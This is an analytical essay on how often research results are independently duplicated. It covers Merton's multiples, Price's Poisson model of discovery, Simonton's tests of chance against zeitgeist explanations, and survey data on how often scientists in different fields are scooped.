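# Which kinds of research contributions are most often independently duplicated

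## What counts as a duplicate and what its rate tells us

Independent discovery happens when two or more researchers reach the same result without knowing of each other's work. The standard example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed in the seventeenth century. Many other results have, so far as anyone knows, a single discoverer. Green fluorescent protein, which makes a species of jellyfish glow, came out of Osamu Shimomura's work on how jellyfish produce light, which few people were studying. A contributor to *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, offered it as a discovery with no near-duplicates. The contributor added that when cell biologists later wanted a protein they could see under a microscope, several laboratories tried this one at the same time, so its use as a marker had several discoverers.

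Scholars have long collected cases like calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 in 1922, and people have since used such lists to argue that discoveries arrive once the state of knowledge is ready for them. In his research review *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy objects that the lists establish only that duplication can happen. Nobody compiled them by checking all discoveries for duplicates, so they can't be used to calculate how often it happens.

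### The terms

The word *multiple*, for a discovery that scientists make independently of one another, comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) included both discoveries made at nearly the same time and those a scientist makes without knowing that somebody else made them years before. A *singleton* is a result that only one researcher or team is known to have reached, so it may turn out to be a multiple if a second discoverer is later found in an archive.

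A researcher is *scooped* ("anticipated" in older texts) when someone else who reached the same result independently publishes it first. The result itself is a multiple, so the researcher who published first also has a duplicated result but was not scooped.

*Replaceability* is how likely others would have been to produce a contribution, and how soon, if its author had not. The *counterfactual delay* is the time between the actual date of the contribution and the date someone else would have produced it. The opening question of the LessWrong thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* is based on the premise that finding a result first did not change much if someone else would have found it shortly afterwards. One commenter objected that if important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one a year early also brings every later one forward by a year, so the gain keeps accruing.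 That seems right only where researchers could not have done the later work without the earlier result.

Duplication rates need sorting by type of contribution, and four types will do.

- An empirical finding made with shared instruments or data, such as the shape of a protein, which structural biologists infer from the way its crystals scatter x-rays and then deposit in a common archive, the Protein Data Bank.
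- An incremental technique, which alters or recombines existing methods. Splicing the gene for green fluorescent protein onto another gene, to see where in the cell the second gene's product ends up, is one.
- A mathematical theorem, for instance Vladimir Arnold's solution in the 1950s to the thirteenth of the problems that David Hilbert had posed in 1900.
- A new conceptual framework, which supplies the terms in which people afterwards put their questions. Natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached separately, is about as clear a case as there is.

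The boundaries leak. Calculus is a technique and a framework, with a good many theorems attached.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The claim that "3% of research is duplicated" could refer to any of three quantities: the share of projects that are scooped, the share of results that two or more teams reach, or the chance that someone else would find a result if its discoverer dropped it.

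The first two can differ widely. Suppose a field produces 100 results in a year, three of them reached by two teams each and the rest by one. Then 3% of results are multiples, and 3 of the 103 projects, again about 3%, lost to a rival. Now suppose that fifty teams all reach the same result, and a single team reaches each of the other 99. Only 1% of results are multiples, but 49 of 149 projects, about a third, lost to a rival. Both figures are correct, but the share of projects that lost is closer to what working scientists experience.

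Replaceability depends on the third quantity, the chance that anyone else would ever have found a result if its discoverer had not. It is the only one of the three that nobody can count, because it concerns events that did not happen.

### From scooping to rediscovery

Clancy's review uses the example of a researcher whose idea takes a year to get from conception to publication, with a 2–3% risk that someone else publishes it within that year. She drops the idea. Clancy assumes that everyone else carries on as before, so the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% in each later year.

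Write *h* for this annual rediscovery probability. The chance that nobody finds the result in a given year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that nobody finds it in *t* years running is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

The chance that the first rediscovery comes in year *k* is (1 − *h*)^(*k* − 1) × *h*, so the mean wait is 1/*h* years.

The 2–3% comes from several sources. In a spring 1966 survey, which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported in 1974, 1.2% of responding scientists said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, and the risk is even throughout, the figure for a whole project is about double, or roughly 2.5%. (A much later count in structural biology, where the records are unusually complete, found 2.9% of proteins.) The table applies the formula to that figure and to three others discussed below.

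| Annual rediscovery probability *h* | Still unfound after 20 years | Still unfound after 50 years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 1,000 years |
| 1.3% | 78% | 53% | about 80 years |
| 2.5% | 60% | 28% | 40 years |
| 10% | 12% | under 1% | 10 years |

A 2.5% annual risk of being scooped, which would not worry most scientists, implies that a dropped idea has less than even odds of reappearing within two decades. The mean wait of 40 years is somewhat pessimistic as a summary because a few very long waits pull it up; half of such results would reappear within about 27 years. Even that is much longer than we would expect if someone else were always about to publish.

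The table includes its lowest figure because some methods of counting duplicates produce rates far below 2%. Clancy comments that at a rate of 0.1%, it would be almost certain that nobody finds what someone else missed.

### Where the assumptions give way

Hagstrom's 2.5% is a risk per project, and the calculation converts it to a risk per year by assuming that a project lasts one year. Two fields with the same scooping rate per project can differ greatly in how replaceable their results are if their projects differ in length. If projects take two years, *h* falls to about 1.3% and 78% of dropped results are still missing after twenty years (Clancy, starting from 2–3%, gets 74–82%). If they take three months, the same 2.5% compounds to nearly 10% a year, and only about 13% of dropped results are still missing after twenty years.

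A constant *h* is harder to defend. Clancy suggests that it could rise as knowledge fills in around a gap and makes the gap easier to notice, or fall as the field moves on and stops looking. If a new instrument puts a result within reach of five teams in the same month, the other four may finish only weeks after the winner. Teams that finish after the winner publishes don't count as having scooped the winner, but the result would still have appeared within the year if the winner had given up. A rate measured up to publication therefore understates *h* for such results.

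*h* also depends on how many people are working on the problem, not only on the result. If each group has an independent 0.5% chance per year of solving it, five groups give an *h* of about 2.5% and twenty-one give about 10%. Merton argued that a multiple shows that if one of its discoverers had failed, another would have succeeded, but that historians usually know only who solved a problem, not how many others tried and failed. He concluded that nobody knows how many scientists, of what competence, it takes to make a solution likely in a given span of time, and that a funder who reduces the number to avoid "wasteful duplication" may prevent a discovery that would otherwise have been inevitable.

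Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which split scientists into two camps that received each other's journals late or not at all. Citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the titles of the two camps' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. If most results had been close to discovery everywhere, we would expect the camps to have kept producing similar papers. Their divergence fits a low *h*, but only loosely, because titles show a paper's topic but not its results, and the war gave both sides new topics to work on.

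If we assume that *h* is the same for every result, we underestimate how long results go unfound. Suppose that 10% of results have an *h* of 10% and the other 90% have one of about 1.7%. The average is still 2.5%, but the mean wait rises from 40 years to 55, and 66% of results are unfound after twenty years, up from 60%. Nearly all of these unfound results are from the neglected 90%. Scooping surveys make the error worse because a crowded result contributes many projects to the sample, while a neglected one contributes one or none.

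There is good reason to think that results do differ in this way, depending on how important they look beforehand. More structural biologists work on a protein when its known features predict many citations. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work had drawn more citations were also more likely to say that someone had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. This evidence is weaker because citations come after the work is published. Clancy concludes that redundancy is high for results that people can tell in advance will matter, because many groups pursue them. He thinks it plausible that nobody would reproduce most other papers and patents within two decades. The 10% in the table is a figure he supposes for the important results, as an illustration.

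He worries about a class in between, ideas that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect." Few people attempt them, so a single researcher who gives up may delay an important discovery for a long time. Green fluorescent protein seems to be an example. Few people studied jellyfish luminescence, which made a second discovery unlikely, and the later rush to use the protein shows how much the discovery mattered. One case picked with hindsight can't establish a rate, though, and nobody has measured *h* for this class of ideas, where it would be most useful to know.

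### Duplicates that never reach the count

The observed rates can miss duplicates in several ways. A team that learns halfway through that another team has beaten it to a result may abandon the work, leaving no second paper to match with the first. Publication also stops others from looking, which matters more over the long run. The people best able to rediscover a result are also the most likely to read about it, and they get little credit for finding it again. A low count of late rediscoveries is therefore very little evidence of how many there would have been if the first discoverer hadn't published.

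Merton took this further than the evidence supports. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, summarises the idea as singletons being "merely forestalled multiples". One of Merton's better cases is Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Nothing discouraged others from making them again, and others did. But forestalled multiples and true singletons would both appear in the record as single discoveries, so we usually can't tell them apart. As a contributor to the LessWrong thread remarks, a singleton is hard to verify unless a long period of neglect followed it. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were neglected in this way, and several scientists then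 rediscovered them.

Merton noted that a finding can be published, go unnoticed and have to be made again. Something similar may be fairly common now. *More of the same?* (2026), a study of whether papers are losing originality, compared passages across large numbers of articles and identified 614 pairs that express essentially the same scientific proposition. It also found that similarity between papers had grown, nearly all of it among pairs with no detected citation between them. Lists of famous multiples would miss these repeats, but a shared proposition is much less than a shared contribution, and a missing citation does not prove that the later author had never read the earlier paper.

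Automated searches also make errors, some of which inflate the count. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) defines simultaneous disruption to include both independent discoveries and cases in which the same authors spread one breakthrough over several papers. A count using this definition includes companion papers, which are not multiples in Merton's sense, unless someone removes them. The criterion can also determine the result. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, treat papers as equivalent when they displace the same older reference, meaning that later authors cite them in its place, and conclude that breakthroughs are typically multiple. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applied a stricter filter to papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It began with 483,809 pairs of papers, kept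 162 as candidates, and found that only 4 of those were on the same topic. The displacement criterion is looser and probably counts some related but distinct papers as duplicates, since one paper can displace a reference by offering a better instrument and another by offering a better theory.

Each of these counts depends on someone deciding that two results are the same, which is harder for ideas than for measurements. Two teams can compare their models of a protein by overlaying them, but scholars still disagree about when two frameworks are the same idea.

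## Why separate researchers reach the same result

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, had to judge whether separate claimants had produced the same thing for each of the 148 inventions and discoveries on their list. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, the two Columbia University sociologists combed scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery they could find that was made between 1420 and 1901. They named five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Steamboats can differ a good deal, so whether five men invented the same thing depends on how broadly we describe it. Compilers also disagree about timing. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia article, restricts the term "multiple discovery" to discoveries that are simultaneous as well as independent, which excludes the late rediscoveries that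 Merton counted.

Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that inventions are inevitable when their preconditions are in place, though nobody can know this in advance, and that no invention depends on one particular inventor. This is the *zeitgeist account* of multiples (from the German for "spirit of the age"), which holds that several people reach a result because the state of knowledge has made it nearly inevitable.

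### Merton's case for inevitability

The idea that separate researchers often make the same discovery was already old when Merton wrote about it. He traced its main parts to Francis Bacon and listed Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the people who had stated it since. He remarked that the idea's own history confirms it, because people kept rediscovering it.

Merton argued in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that scientists start from a common stock of knowledge, sharpen their ideas on one another and follow methodical procedures that make individual intelligence matter less. Practical needs then draw many of them to the same problem. In the seventeenth century, the need to find a ship's longitude drew attention to the moon's motion. But need alone wasn't enough. Newton's lunar theory also required the framework of his *Principia*, and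 the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited what he could do with it.

If discovery works like this, duplication is normal, and Merton concluded that singletons (discoveries made only once) are the cases that need a special explanation. Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among the more plausible arguments for this view. People who hurry into print evidently believe that somebody else is close. But they could be mistaken, and even a 2–3% chance of losing a year's work to a rival might justify rushing.

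Merton had a larger collection of multiples than Ogburn and Thomas, and he and Elinor Barber examined 264 of them in detail. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) reports that intense priority conflicts arose over 92% of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 72% of those from the eighteenth century, 59% from the second half of the nineteenth and 33% from the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought that as more people entered each field, scientists came to expect others to reach the same results and were slower to assume that a rival had stolen theirs.

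That may be right, but some of the decline may also come from how cases got into the sample. A seventeenth-century duplicate that nobody fought over left fewer records, so historians are more likely to have missed it.

Merton thought this view left room for genius. He proposed that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. Part of his evidence was the number of multiples that involved undeniable geniuses. This is suggestive, but a scientist who makes many discoveries will appear in more multiples than one who makes only a few, even if every discovery has the same chance of being a multiple.

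### Price's apples

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a model in which duplicate discoveries arise by chance, without any discovery being inevitable. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach into a tree of 1,000 apples and grab one at random. The apples are results that people could find, and each man is one attempt. Some apples end up in one hand, some in two or three, and many in none. In this model, a result found three times was no more ready to be found than the rest.

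When there are many attempts and each has a small chance of hitting any given result, the number of discoverers per result follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* e^(−*m*) / *k*!

The share of findable results that have exactly *k* discoverers is P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!, where *m* is the average number of discoverers per findable result, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, with 0! = 1. In Price's orchard, the apples are findable results and the men are researchers. There are as many men as apples, so *m* = 1. Nobody takes e^(−1), or 37%, of the apples. Another 37% are in exactly one hand, and the remaining 26% are in two or more. About 42% of the apples that are taken (26.4/63.2) are therefore multiples.

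Price compared these shares with the sizes of the multiples that Merton had reported in 1961.

| Discoverers per result | Expected among 1,000 results, *m* = 1 | Merton's 264 multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | outside the sample |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

Price's model matches the data well for pairs and quadruplets, fairly well for triplets and poorly for five or more. This is impressive for a model that ignores history, and it undermines the argument that multiple discoveries show inevitability. Ogburn and Thomas inferred from results with several discoverers that such results had been bound to appear. That inference fails in Price's model, because every apple had the same chance of being picked, including the 368 that nobody picked, and only luck determined which ones several people chose.

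How many multiples would we see if discoveries really were close to inevitable? The formula gives an answer for any *m*.

| *m* | Nobody finds it | One discoverer | Two or more | Multiples as a share of found results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 93% |

In Price's model, researchers find 98% of what is findable when *m* is about 4, and 93% of found results are then multiples. A science in which nearly everything was inevitable would therefore contain very few singletons, unless something stopped the later discoverers from finishing or publishing. Merton had to assume this happened, and so treated singletons as forestalled multiples. Price's model accounts for singletons without that assumption, since they are 58% of everything found at *m* = 1.

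Duplication is again more common if we count people instead of results. In Price's orchard, a man who takes an apple has a 63% chance of finding that someone else has taken it too, although only 42% of the taken apples have more than one taker. So even in this model, where chance determines who finds what, a discoverer is more likely than not to be replaceable. The model differs from Ogburn and Thomas's view in how close to certain that replacement is.

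### Simonton's tests

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises a 1978 paper in which he found that the Poisson model can predict almost all of the variation in the sizes of multiples, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are too improbable to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", so scientific advance is largely indeterminate. He also thought that luck plays such a large part that the theory of great geniuses explains discovery no better than social determinism does.

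Simonton suspected that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. That seems likely, since a historian has six chances to notice a result with six discoverers and only two to notice a pair. These omissions would affect the estimate of *m*. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of pairs equals *m*/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 pairs give an *m* of about 0.85, which leaves 43% of findable results without a discoverer. If historians had missed half of the pairs and none of the triplets, *m* would be about 0.43, and 65% of findable results would have no discoverer. Adding the missing pairs would therefore make discovery look less inevitable, even though it increases the number of known duplicates.

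In 1979 Simonton tested three explanations for multiples (zeitgeist, genius and chance) using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He examined how multiples were distributed, both overall and within single disciplines, and how a scientist's eminence related to taking part in multiples and to being first. Chance fit the data best, followed by zeitgeist. He then combined the main features of all three in one probabilistic account.

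Checking within disciplines is useful because pooling can hide differences. If most problems attract several solvers in one discipline and none in another, the combined distribution might not describe either. Disciplines are still a poor stand-in for contribution types. A duplication rate for chemistry, for example, averages over measured quantities, new methods of synthesis and theories of the chemical bond. Mathematics comes closest to being an exception, since so much of its output is theorems.

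Simonton's *chance-configuration account* explains the random draws by proposing that scientists combine ideas more or less blindly and keep the few combinations that hold together. The Information Philosopher's *Dean Keith Simonton* traces this to Donald Campbell, who described the growth of knowledge as blind variation followed by selective retention, as in biological evolution. Two scientists who have absorbed the same ideas will therefore sometimes arrive at the same combination.

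Simonton's later book *Creativity in Science* (2004) makes the stronger claim that logic, genius and zeitgeist appear "mostly superfluous", since chance can account for the detailed features of scientific careers and communities. This goes too far for multiples. The Poisson formula takes *m* as given, so it doesn't explain why there were several attempts at the electric railway in the nineteenth century and none in the fifteenth, when nobody had a motor. Shared knowledge determines which discoveries are possible and how many people attempt them. Chance can then determine who makes which discovery. The 1979 combination of the theories seems to me more defensible.

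### What publication does to the count

The simple Poisson model assumes that one discovery has no effect on the chance of another. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that this ignores the fact that scientists publish their results. They proposed a version with "negative contagion", in which each discovery makes a further one less likely. They argued that most people stop working on a problem once they hear it has a solution.

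A field can have few duplicates simply because its researchers learn of each other's results quickly. Suppose that discoverers arrive at each findable result at an average rate of one per decade. If publication has no effect on that rate, after ten years 37% of results are still unfound and 26% have two or more discoverers, so multiples make up 42% of found results. If the first publication halves the rate, 37% are still unfound, because nothing changes until somebody publishes, but only 15% have two or more discoverers, and multiples fall to about a quarter of found results. If publication stopped everyone else at once, there would be no multiples, and 37% would still be unfound.

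Communication also leads to duplicate work, because scientists who read the same journals and use the same techniques are more likely to think of the same next step. A field with excellent communication may start many duplicate projects but finish few of them.

Negative contagion does not explain the largest multiples, however. It predicts fewer of them than a simple Poisson distribution, which already predicts too few. Merton's sample has 17 results with five or more discoverers, while Price's model predicts 4. His sample is not unusual, since *Is Science Inevitable?* reports longer tails than a Poisson distribution in four separate datasets. Communication may well suppress duplicates, but something else must be producing the largest multiples.

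The most likely explanation is that some results are much easier to reach than others. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Edison's work that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before him. With *m* = 1, the chance that a given result has 24 discoverers is less than one in a trillion trillion. Some of the 23 probably knew of earlier attempts, and their bulbs were not all alike, but correcting for this could not plausibly make the light bulb an average result. The zeitgeist account explains this case better, since many people wanted electric light and had the materials to try to make it.

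### The results nobody finds

The Poisson distribution became famous through a case where the number of zero counts was known. *Tutorial 5*, a statistics lesson, gives the figures that Ladislaus Bortkiewicz collected on soldiers killed by horse kicks. Of 200 corps-years (one army corps observed for one year), 109 had no deaths, 65 had one, 22 had two, 3 had three and 1 had four. The Poisson formula gives 108.7, 66.3, 20.2, 4.1 and 0.6. Bortkiewicz could check the zeros because a corps with no deaths still filed its records.

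Undiscovered results leave no records, and the lists of multiples also omit results found only once. Anyone who fits a distribution to these lists is therefore inferring the numbers of both from the pairs, triplets and larger groups. The 37% figure for undiscovered results comes entirely from the formula.

The estimated share of results that remain unfound depends on the formula. Results may vary in how easy they are to find, so that *m* is small for most of them and large for a few. In one simple version of this (an exponential spread of *m*, with an average of 0.43), each size of multiple is 30% as common as the size below it. Given Merton's 179 pairs, this version predicts 54 triplets, 16 quadruplets and 7 larger multiples, which is closer to his 51, 17 and 17 than Price's 61, 15 and 4. But it also raises the unfound share from 37% to 70% and lowers the share of found results that are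 multiples from 42% to 30%.

So a model's good fit to the known multiples is very little help in estimating how much science has missed. Even the improved version assumes that every result has some chance of discovery. If we added 10,000 results that nobody ever attempts, no list of multiples would change, but the unfound share in Price's orchard would rise from 37% to 94%. Simulated models of discovery have the same problem, because they can produce multiples of the same sizes with different numbers of undiscovered results.

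Given this objection, Simonton can't establish from the lists that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail to appear, and Merton can't establish that hardly any do. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once and getting the same outcome each time. The Poisson work does establish the narrower point that a long list of multiples is compatible with a science that misses many possible discoveries.

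### Where the accounts disagree

On the zeitgeist account, duplication should be common wherever researchers share the prerequisites for a result. Empirical findings from shared instruments or data are the clearest candidates, because the instrument or dataset is most of what a discoverer needs. Incremental techniques should come next, since everyone in a field knows the existing methods. Theorems should be duplicated once the necessary lemmas are published. New frameworks can also be duplicated if several people face the same unexplained facts. The usual example is Thomas Kuhn's study of energy conservation.

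On the chance account, the rate of duplication depends on how many attempts researchers make and how many ideas each discovery combines. Suppose that 100 ideas are in circulation in a field and that researchers try 5,000 combinations at random. There are 4,950 possible pairs of ideas, so each pair is tried about once on average, and about 42% of the pairs that are tried at all are tried more than once. If a discovery needs three ideas, there are 161,700 possible combinations and the figure drops to about 1.5%. With four ideas it is below 0.1%. Real researchers don't choose at random, so these percentages are only an illustration, but they show how steeply duplication falls as discoveries require more ideas. Techniques that join two familiar methods should therefore have many duplicates, while frameworks that bring together several unfamiliar ideas should have very few.

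The two accounts differ less if we consider Merton's full view. He said that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the prerequisites accumulate *and* an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. He also distinguished routine problems, which are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously, from basic ones, which he thought might need several parallel efforts to be solved at all. A neglected problem should therefore produce few duplicates on either account.

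The zeitgeist and chance accounts differ most on problems that many people with the same background knowledge are working on, and whose solutions combine many elements. On the zeitgeist account, several people should still solve such a problem independently, while on the chance account usually only one person or nobody should. Testing this requires a way to count the elements in a discovery before looking at how many people made it. The elements are hard to count. Natural selection, for example, looks simple if we describe it as inherited variation plus a struggle to survive, but complicated if we include everything Darwin and Wallace had to learn about species before they could see that the two belonged together.

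## How often scientists in different fields are scooped

Lists of multiples leave out results that only one person found. Surveys can include them, because scientists who have never been scooped also respond. Hagstrom's 1966 survey is especially useful because he asked scientists in several fields the same questions.

Hagstrom drew a random sample of mathematicians and statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at US universities that offered graduate degrees in those subjects. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008), which reused his data, reports that 1,947 people responded, a response rate of 89%. With a rate that high, the results can't have been skewed much even if scooped scientists were more willing to respond than others.

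Clancy reports that, besides the 1.2% who had already lost their current project to a rival, 63% of the respondents said they had been scooped at least once in their careers and 16% more than once. Hagstrom writes in *Competition in Science* (1974) that these rates differed by discipline and that he could explain the differences only "to some extent". Scientists who published a lot were more likely to have been scooped, which is a reason to be careful with the 63%.

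### What a career rate measures

A scientist's chance of having been scooped at least once grows with each project. If the risk is 2.5% per project, that chance reaches 63% after about 39 projects. So most scientists can have been scooped at some point even if nearly all of their projects were not.

Fields also differ in how many projects a scientist completes. Hong and Walsh give the average output and experience of the scientists in a second survey, from 1998. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those averages, on the assumption that every paper is a project with the same 2.5% risk and that scientists always published at their 1998 pace.

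| Field | Papers in two years | Years since PhD | Papers so far | Scooped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 5.2 | 25 | 65 | 81% |
| Physics | 4.1 | 22 | 45 | 68% |
| Mathematics | 2.5 | 17 | 21 | 42% |

The biologists' career rate is nearly double the mathematicians', even though the calculation assumes the same risk for a theorem as for a cell biologist's measurement. The real numbers would differ, partly because a paper with five authors counts toward five careers. But if a survey found that many more biologists than mathematicians had been scooped, that alone wouldn't show that theorems are harder to duplicate.

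Hagstrom's two career figures imply that 37% of scientists had never been scooped, 47% had been scooped once and 16% more than once. That is fewer repeats than chance would produce. If scoops fell at random and everyone faced the same risk, a Poisson distribution with 37% at zero would put 37% at one and 26% at two or more. If some scientists faced a higher risk than others, the expected share of repeats would be even larger. Something must be reducing the repeats or the reports of them. Hagstrom found that competition leads scientists to change specialties, so some may move away from crowded problems after being scooped. Some may also misremember, since it is easier to recall having been scooped than to count the occasions.

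### From current work to a whole project

The 1.2% figure avoids the problem of career length because it comes from the question "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" One of the five possible answers was "I have already been anticipated".

Doubling the 1.2% gives 2.4% per project, which Clancy rounds to 2.5%. This assumes that the risk of being scooped is even throughout a project, that respondents are halfway through on average, and that each has only one project.

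Only about 23 people gave this answer, so sampling error alone means the risk per project could be anywhere from roughly 1.5% to 3.5%. That is also too few people for a useful comparison of fields. Hagstrom's sample covered six groups (mathematics, chemistry, theoretical physics, experimental physics, experimental biology and other biology), so an even split would leave about four scooped people in each, and one group could easily have two and another six by chance.

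The assumptions behind the doubling matter more than sampling error. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Risk per project implied by 1.2% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Each respondent has three projects under way | 0.8% |
| Half of those scooped have already dropped the project and started another | about 5% |
| Rivals publish only during the last quarter of a project | 9.6% |

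The question was about "current research", which would have meant several projects for many scientists, and this lowers the estimate. The other two changes raise it. A scientist who has just been scooped has good reason to start something else, and would then be answering about a new project. Rivals will tend to publish late in a project if everyone started when the same instrument or dataset became available.

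These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows how completely. Hagstrom's figure suggests that the typical academic project in 1966 had a few per cent risk of being scooped. The count of duplicated proteins mentioned earlier, 2.9%, is close to this, though it covers only one kind of finding.

### Worry by field

Most of the evidence that directly compares fields is about how much scientists worry about being scooped. Hong and Walsh compared the answers to Hagstrom's survey with those to the 1998 survey, which used nearly the same wording. In the table, "worried" means at least slightly concerned about being scooped, and "guarded" means not feeling safe discussing current work with everybody doing similar research.

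| Field | Worried, 1966 | Worried, 1998 | Guarded, 1966 | Guarded, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

In 1966, mathematicians, physicists and biologists had similar levels of worry about being scooped, with physicists a little more worried than mathematicians. By 1998, biologists were clearly the most worried, and Hong and Walsh used a statistical model to attribute most of the overall rise in worry to them. Experimental biologists were producing empirical findings in both years, so the type of contribution can't explain the change. Crowding could explain it, as Hong and Walsh note that the number of researchers had grown faster than the rewards they compete for.

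Some of the change may come from the samples. The 1998 survey had a response rate of 51%, and only 38 mathematicians answered the question about being scooped. Its biologists came from societies for biochemistry, molecular biology and cell biology, fields that may have been more competitive than the experimental biology Hagstrom sampled. Hong and Walsh repeated the comparison using a 1968 survey of biomedical researchers at two hospitals in place of Hagstrom's biologists, and secrecy had still risen. They could not check worry the same way because the 1968 survey's answers on it were not published in enough detail.

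Even a perfect measure of worry would be a poor guide to how often scientists are scooped. The share who are worried depends heavily on how much concern we count as worry. *Competition in Science* describes about a third of Hagstrom's respondents as concerned about their current work, while Hong and Walsh's count, which includes the slightly concerned, is 64% for three of his fields. It is reasonable to be slightly concerned about a 2.5% risk. Structural biologists, whose guesses can be checked against records, overestimate their risk. Younger scientists worried more in Hagstrom's survey, although they had had less time to be scooped.

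Hong and Walsh's table doesn't separate fear of being scooped from being scooped either, because they followed Hagstrom in combining people who had already been scooped with those who were "very concerned". The first group was only 1.2%, so combining the two hardly affects the 1966 totals, but the table can't provide a second estimate of the risk per project.

Worry about being scooped could still affect how much duplication occurs. In the 1998 data, it was the strongest predictor of secrecy, and its effect was about three times as large among biologists as among mathematicians and physicists. Secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to avoid repeating work, as Hong and Walsh mention. *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) reports the same behaviour from focus groups with 51 US scientists. None of the moderators'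 questions were about competition, but participants kept raising it and described a decline in the open sharing of information and methods.

Hagstrom was less worried about competition. In a passage that Anderson and colleagues quote, he argued that competition leading to independent multiple discovery ensures that discoveries "will be incorporated into the body of current scientific knowledge". This benefits results that would otherwise go unnoticed, like Mendel's.

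### Later evidence from single fields

Surveys about preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, give more recent figures. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* reports that about 2% of respondents to a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, said they had lost priority or their choice of journal because they posted a preprint. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* reports that 0.7% of respondents to bioRxiv's 2019 survey said preprinting had kept them out of the journal they wanted. The 2% isn't directly comparable to Hagstrom's 2.5%, because it is a share of people and excludes scoops that had nothing to do with a preprint.

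A scoop isn't always an independent duplicate, either. In *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, a small study of how scientists share their work, six respondents said they had been scooped. In four cases, another team had been working on the same research independently. Another respondent had presented a poster at a closed meeting and later saw attendees present the same work. Six cases are far too few to correct Hagstrom's figure, but if any of his 23 cases involved copying, the rate of true duplication was below 2.5%.

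Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as the same result. One of the six said that others had published "results similar to mine", but that this hadn't affected the respondent's own ability to publish. A mathematician might say they were scooped only if someone else proved the same theorem, while a biologist might say so if someone else published a paper on the same gene. If so, their answers to the same question would describe different events.

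In computing, the recent evidence is again mostly about worry over being scooped. Thirteen participants in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of preprinting, discussed how quickly their fields now produce papers. One posted preprints as a way of "putting a time stamp on the idea". Another said she missed the earlier part of her PhD, when people chased trends less. Chasing trends should increase duplication of every type of contribution, because it leads more people to work on the same problems.

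AI tools may be changing the risk of being scooped in mathematics. A respondent quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) says that another group used AI to scoop a "moderate result". In a second case, a lab showed unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who then sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The lab was beaten to the proof, but this is not a multiple in Merton's sense because the visitor got the problem from the lab.

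A third respondent, who does not use AI, says some mathematicians ask around before starting a problem to avoid competing with one another. This custom works when a serious attempt takes months and colleagues know who is making one. It protects much less against someone who can try a problem with a single prompt. These individual accounts don't show how often mathematicians are scooped, but they are a reason not to assume that the mathematicians' answers from 1966 or 1998 still hold.

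### Why fields are a poor stand-in for types of contribution

Most disciplines mix types of contribution, though mathematics does so less than the others. The results for physics are especially hard to interpret because Hong and Walsh merged Hagstrom's theoretical and experimental physicists. The split between those two groups was the only one in his sample that came close to separating types of contribution.

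Studying a narrower field only slightly reduces the mix of research contributions. Gaston's *Originality and competition in science* (1973) covers only British high-energy physicists, but some of them develop theories of particles, others measure particles with shared accelerators, and both groups also invent techniques.

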